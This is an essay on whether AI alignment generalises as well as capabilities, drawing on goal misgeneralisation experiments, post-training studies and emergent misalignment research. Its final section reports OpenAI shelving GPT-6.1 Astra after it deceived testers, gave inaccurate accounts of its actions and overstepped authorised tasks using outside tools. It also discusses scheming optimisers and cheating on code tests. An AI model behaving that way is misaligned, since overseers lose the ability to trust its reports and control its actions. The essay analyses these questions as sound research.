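As part of his case for a simple core, Yudkowsky claims that training corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals. In his list for MIRI, he concludes from this that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." To *generalise* here means to carry over to situations unlike those in training. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls this gap between capabilities and alignment one of the most central technical challenges in the field.

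Yudkowsky thinks the gap is dangerous because developers can't teach a system to avoid catastrophes by letting it cause some and then correcting it. They have to train it while it is too weak to do much harm, and the restraints it learns must still hold when it is far more capable. He expects a sharp rise in ability to give the system many new options at once, so several restraints could fail at about the same time.

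*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, illustrates the difference with a model that learned to favour 2 as the first digit of logarithms, because nearly all the logarithm answers in its training data began with 2. When the model later uses a wrong logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and correct it. The essay compares this with a model that has learned from human ratings to be nice, but also to make people depend on it. That model may notice that it encourages dependence, but whether it tries to stop depends on what it already values.

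The essay adds that almost any training makes a system more capable, even when the developers make mistakes. If they meant to supply weather data and supplied Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model would still know more than before. But a similar mistake with examples of niceness would probably teach it to value something else.

This contrast is strongest for broad values such as kindness. Developers can train on restraints that people can check, such as not opening files outside an authorised folder. But that correction continues only while somebody checks and acts on the results, whereas a bad simulation is a problem for any agent that needs the bridge to stand. Abilities don't always carry over either. The models in Han and colleagues' tests could write simple programs in Python but mostly failed to do so in an unfamiliar language.

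### Is judging easier than doing?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge took the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks judging whether an outcome is good is much easier than bringing it about, so a system's values should carry over better than its skills.

Part of Millidge's evidence comes from how developers train language models on human preferences. They usually build a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the main model to earn high ratings from it. The reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. This suggests that the large model has already learned most of what it needs to judge an answer. Millidge thinks it learns this from ordinary text, because people often write about values.

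He also points out that checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. Caution is also simpler for values. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, but a system unsure how the world works still has to find a plan that succeeds.

Millidge and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different things. Most of Millidge's evidence is about whether a system can recognise good outcomes, while Yudkowsky's claim is about what the system pursues. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty very well without being honest. Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how developers could instil values in the part of a system that acts without planning. But if he is right about recognition, a capable system will already contain something close to the concept that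 Wentworth wanted to put in its goal slot.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, questioned in a December 2025 talk whether alignment has to generalise perfectly. He finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange motives, which would make them behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations. But he argues that a catastrophe requires them to behave oddly in the situations that matter and in a way that gives them power. Researchers can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that an image classifier labels it a school bus, but people can still trust the classifier with ordinary photographs. Carlsmith also says he knows of no good argument that a small flaw in a system's willingness to accept correction would make that willingness fail entirely.

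A small flaw in a restraint matters more the harder the system searches. If a restraint wrongly lets through one harmful plan in 10,000, a system that considers a single plan will rarely come across one. A system that considers 100,000 will come across about ten, and if those plans score well because they ignore the restraint, it will tend to choose one of them. Millidge similarly concedes that a model trained hard against a reward model may find answers the reward model wrongly rates highly. Carlsmith also thinks the hard part is keeping a system from using illegitimate means when it pursues long-term results tenaciously and creatively.

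### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a system can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal. Its agents were trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

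When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It sometimes picked up the coin only because the coin was in its way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

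The experiment illustrates Yudkowsky's claim, but the agent had no chance to learn during training that the coin mattered, because the coin was always in the same place. The obstacles varied from level to level, so it had many chances to learn to dodge them. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was.

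Varied training can therefore teach the right goal if developers know what to vary. Knowing what to vary is easy in a game with one coin, but Yudkowsky worries about situations that developers can't safely include in training, such as a real opportunity for the system to overpower them.

Langosco and colleagues also found a case where an agent pursued a means as though it were an end. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests, each of which used up one key. They then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

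To distinguish a wrong goal from mere incompetence, the researchers compared two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through a level. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward $R$. In the other, it is a "device" $d$, a fixed policy with no goal. They count a failure as a wrong goal if the agent earns little of the intended reward and

$$\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)>\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

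where $p$ is the probability of the path under each explanation and $\eta$ is how likely that explanation was to begin with. The answer depends on the values chosen for $\eta$, which are the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed nobody can avoid.

CoinRun shows that an agent can keep its skill without having the goal its developers intended, but not that the skill is separate from the goal the agent actually has. An agent that learned to run right and jump over whatever is in the way has a habit that combines skill and goal, and it might be very bad at running left. The agent's *actor*, which chose its moves, and its *critic*, which estimated future reward, had also learned different substitutes for the coin, so correcting the agent's goal might have required changing both.

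### What does post-training add?

Language models acquire most of their restraints in post-training, so it matters how deeply post-training changes a model. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from predicting text, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for this later training, so they assembled a training set of 1,000 prompts and responses.

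Critics found that performance on many tasks kept improving with much more training. Part of the disagreement was about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on Kolmogorov complexity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

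$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\text{length of the shortest program that scores at least }\delta\text{ on }T\text{ using }\theta.$$

On this definition, the hypothesis is that access to the trained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. The program might contain a prompt, some examples to train on, or a small set of extra parameters. No one can calculate the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit.

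The researchers tested three open models trained only to predict text, which initially solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters of text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, nearly 300 times as much information for about six more percentage points. The hypothesis and its critics can therefore both be right, since a small addition is enough for good performance but not for the best.

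Post-training made the models' abilities much easier to use. Beforehand, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its highest mathematics score. Afterwards, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits barely changed the score. But the post-training data included practice material for the same test, which could partly explain the change.

Another model, SmolLM3, fits the hypothesis less well. Before post-training, it needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. That is roughly the size of its 3 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the program was in effect a new copy of the model. Post-training also raised its best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which suggests it did more than make existing abilities easier to use.

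In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the base models solved at least as many problems when given enough attempts. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues argued the same year that base models already have the reasoning methods they need, and that training mainly teaches them when to use each one. But a team at Nvidia reported that much longer training produced solutions that the base model didn't find however many attempts it had.

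Whether an ability counts as "already present" depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Byrnes's model, which gets each of 20 steps right 10% of the time, would need about $10^{20}$ attempts. Both models have some chance of producing the answer, but it would be misleading to say that training had merely selected an ability the second model already had.

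A short program that changes a model's behaviour would not show that the behaviour is located in a separate part of the network. The instruction "Answer in French" is very short, but it changes every word of the answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information it takes to bring out useful skills, and their findings may not hold for restraints.

### How much ability do restraints cost?

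People can weaken some restraints in language models with little loss of ability. If restraints are separable from abilities, we might expect that developers can also add restraints with little loss of ability.

A comparison by OpenAI researchers provides some of the best recent evidence. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one copy, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction. That copy did at least as well on every test of ability they report:

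| Test | Usual training | With 5% on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The gains in science and software are too large to be chance, but the other two gains could be luck. The paper doesn't establish why the scores rose. The training may have taught the model to check its work, or the model may have cheated less in software tasks, where a trick that passes the visible tests may not solve the problem.

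The training did make the model refuse more often, which can make a model less useful even if it keeps all its abilities. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% in alignment tests, many of which invite bad behaviour, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations.

These figures measure the effect of a small amount of extra training, so they don't show how much restraints reduce capability overall. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning without any safety training. All three reached the scores expected for their size and amount of training, so they evidently didn't need restraints to learn these skills. But the study didn't include a version with safety training for comparison.

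The same experiment shows that some attempts to shape a model's character have little lasting effect. Before reasoning training, one version of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, another on 230,000 about AI systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither. The first did best and the second worst on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations, the first two usually scored about the same, and on tasks that required action, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

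Training on text about good behaviour therefore had much less effect than rewarding good behaviour did in the other study. The two studies used different models and data, so the kind of training may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the faded effects suggest that a model can get better at reasoning while losing most of what an earlier stage of training taught it about conduct.

### When narrow training changes character

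Changing one trained restraint can affect others, which would not happen if each were a separate filter. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. Jagadeesh and colleagues summarise this and later research as showing that a model that learns one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, may also start giving harmful advice, deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

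They found a similar effect themselves. They trained a model to give bad medical advice, and its score on a health test fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on alignment questions unrelated to medicine fell by 0.46. A model that had been rewarded for beneficial traits before this training lost almost as much on the health test, 0.31, but only 0.07 on the alignment questions. The second model had also had more reinforcement learning overall, so its resistance may not come from the beneficial traits in particular.

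Good behaviour can spread in the same way. When the researchers limited the 5% of special training to conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code. Across all 19, it improved by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

The *persona selection model*, which Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2026, offers an explanation for why training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, a model that learns to predict text learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*. Post-training then brings out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines its traits. On this account, narrow training can have wider effects because it changes the character.

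We can see how this might work by treating training as evidence about who is writing. Imagine a model that could be simulating either a careful programmer, with a probability of 95%, or a malicious one, with a probability of 5%. The careful programmer writes insecure code 2% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. After a single piece of insecure code, the probability of the malicious programmer rises to

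$$\frac{0.05\times0.8}{0.05\times0.8+0.95\times0.02}\approx 68\%.$$

A malicious programmer is likely to give bad advice on other subjects too. Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why training on insecure code might teach a model more than how to write it. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found further evidence inside networks, where activation patterns corresponding to toxic personas influence a model's behaviour across many tasks.

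The character is not a single trait, however. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many tests of alignment and found an average correlation of 0.107 between tests. The largest shared factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. By contrast, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between tests of ability. The two studies covered different models, but the gap between the correlations is large enough to suggest that good conduct is much less unified than ability.

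Emergent misalignment shows that restraints can be linked to one another, which is different from being linked to ability. Someone who becomes dishonest at work may also become dishonest at home without getting worse at arithmetic. If a model's restraints all depend on its persona, developers couldn't easily change just one, but they might be able to replace the whole persona without making the model much less capable. To show that restraints are linked to ability, researchers would have to find that models lose skills when their character changes.

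### Is there an optimiser behind the persona?

The persona selection model leaves open what produces the persona. One possibility is that the rest of the network has no goals and is like a novelist's knowledge of how people think and talk, which can produce a saint or a murderer equally well. Goals and restraints would then belong to the persona, while every persona could draw on the same ability to plan. That ability would be separate from goals in quite a strong sense, although each planned action would still depend on knowledge stored in billions of parameters.

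Alternatively, the network might contain an optimiser that has its own goal and plays the assistant because that earns reward. People who worry about scheming have this possibility in mind. Such an optimiser could keep its goal while the persona changed, and training the persona to be kind or honest would not make the optimiser safer.

Emergent misalignment is some evidence against the second possibility in the models studied so far. An optimiser that was playing a character to get reward would have reason to write insecure code where training rewarded it and to behave well everywhere else. Instead, the bad behaviour spread to situations where it earned no reward, as we would expect if training had changed the character itself. But we can infer little from this about models trained with far longer reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which rewards them for getting results more than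 for imitating any character in their training text.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

A recent case shows why it is hard to tell a powerful optimiser from a poorly trained restraint. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did in OpenAI's tests, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, without checking back for instructions.

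At the same time, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

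One reading is that a core optimiser was working against its restraints. An agent that is better at getting round obstacles will get round more kinds of them, and having to ask permission is an obstacle to finishing a task. Reporting its actions in full could be another, if the report led the user to intervene. This reading fits Yudkowsky's view that obedience is hard to combine with general reasoning about means and ends, the view behind his arithmetic analogy. An earlier comparison also fits it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

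The other reading is that the model hadn't learned its restraints well enough. Developers can easily reward an agent for finishing, but teaching it exactly when to stop and ask is harder. If the agent doesn't distinguish well between a difficult step and a forbidden one, training it to persist will make it more likely to attempt both.

An agent might get stuck on 100 tasks, 80 because the next step is difficult and 20 because it needs permission. If it can't tell these apart and continues half the time, it gives up on 40 difficult tasks and oversteps its authority in 10. If training makes it continue 90% of the time, it gives up on only 8 difficult tasks but oversteps in 18. The agent has become both less lazy and less obedient, even though it does no planning and training changed only how often it continues.

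An agent that could tell difficult tasks from those that need permission might push on in 90% of the former and only 5% of the latter. It would then give up on 8 difficult tasks and overstep in 1 that needs permission. Telling them apart takes skill, because users rarely spell out everything they have authorised. In this respect, a restraint on scope may depend on ability instead of competing with it. Leela's learned caution overrides good moves in some positions, which shows that a restraint can work badly when it doesn't fit the situation.

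The case also helps explain why Jagadeesh and colleagues found no loss of ability while Jain described a trade-off. Science questions rarely involve anything the model lacks permission to do, so a restraint on scope does not reduce the model's performance on them. The restraint can matter a great deal in long tasks, where the quickest route may use a tool or account that the user never mentioned.

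The published accounts don't settle which reading is right, partly because both predict that persistence and overstepping will rise together. The readings differ more in their predictions about further training. If the model learned the restraint poorly, training on varied cases of permission should teach it to stay within its scope in new kinds of task while remaining persistent where it has authority, much as the CoinRun agent learned to find coins in new places. If the restraint is holding back a separate optimiser, the same training should stop the familiar violations, but new ones should appear as the model gets better at planning. OpenAI says it will investigate what caused the regression.
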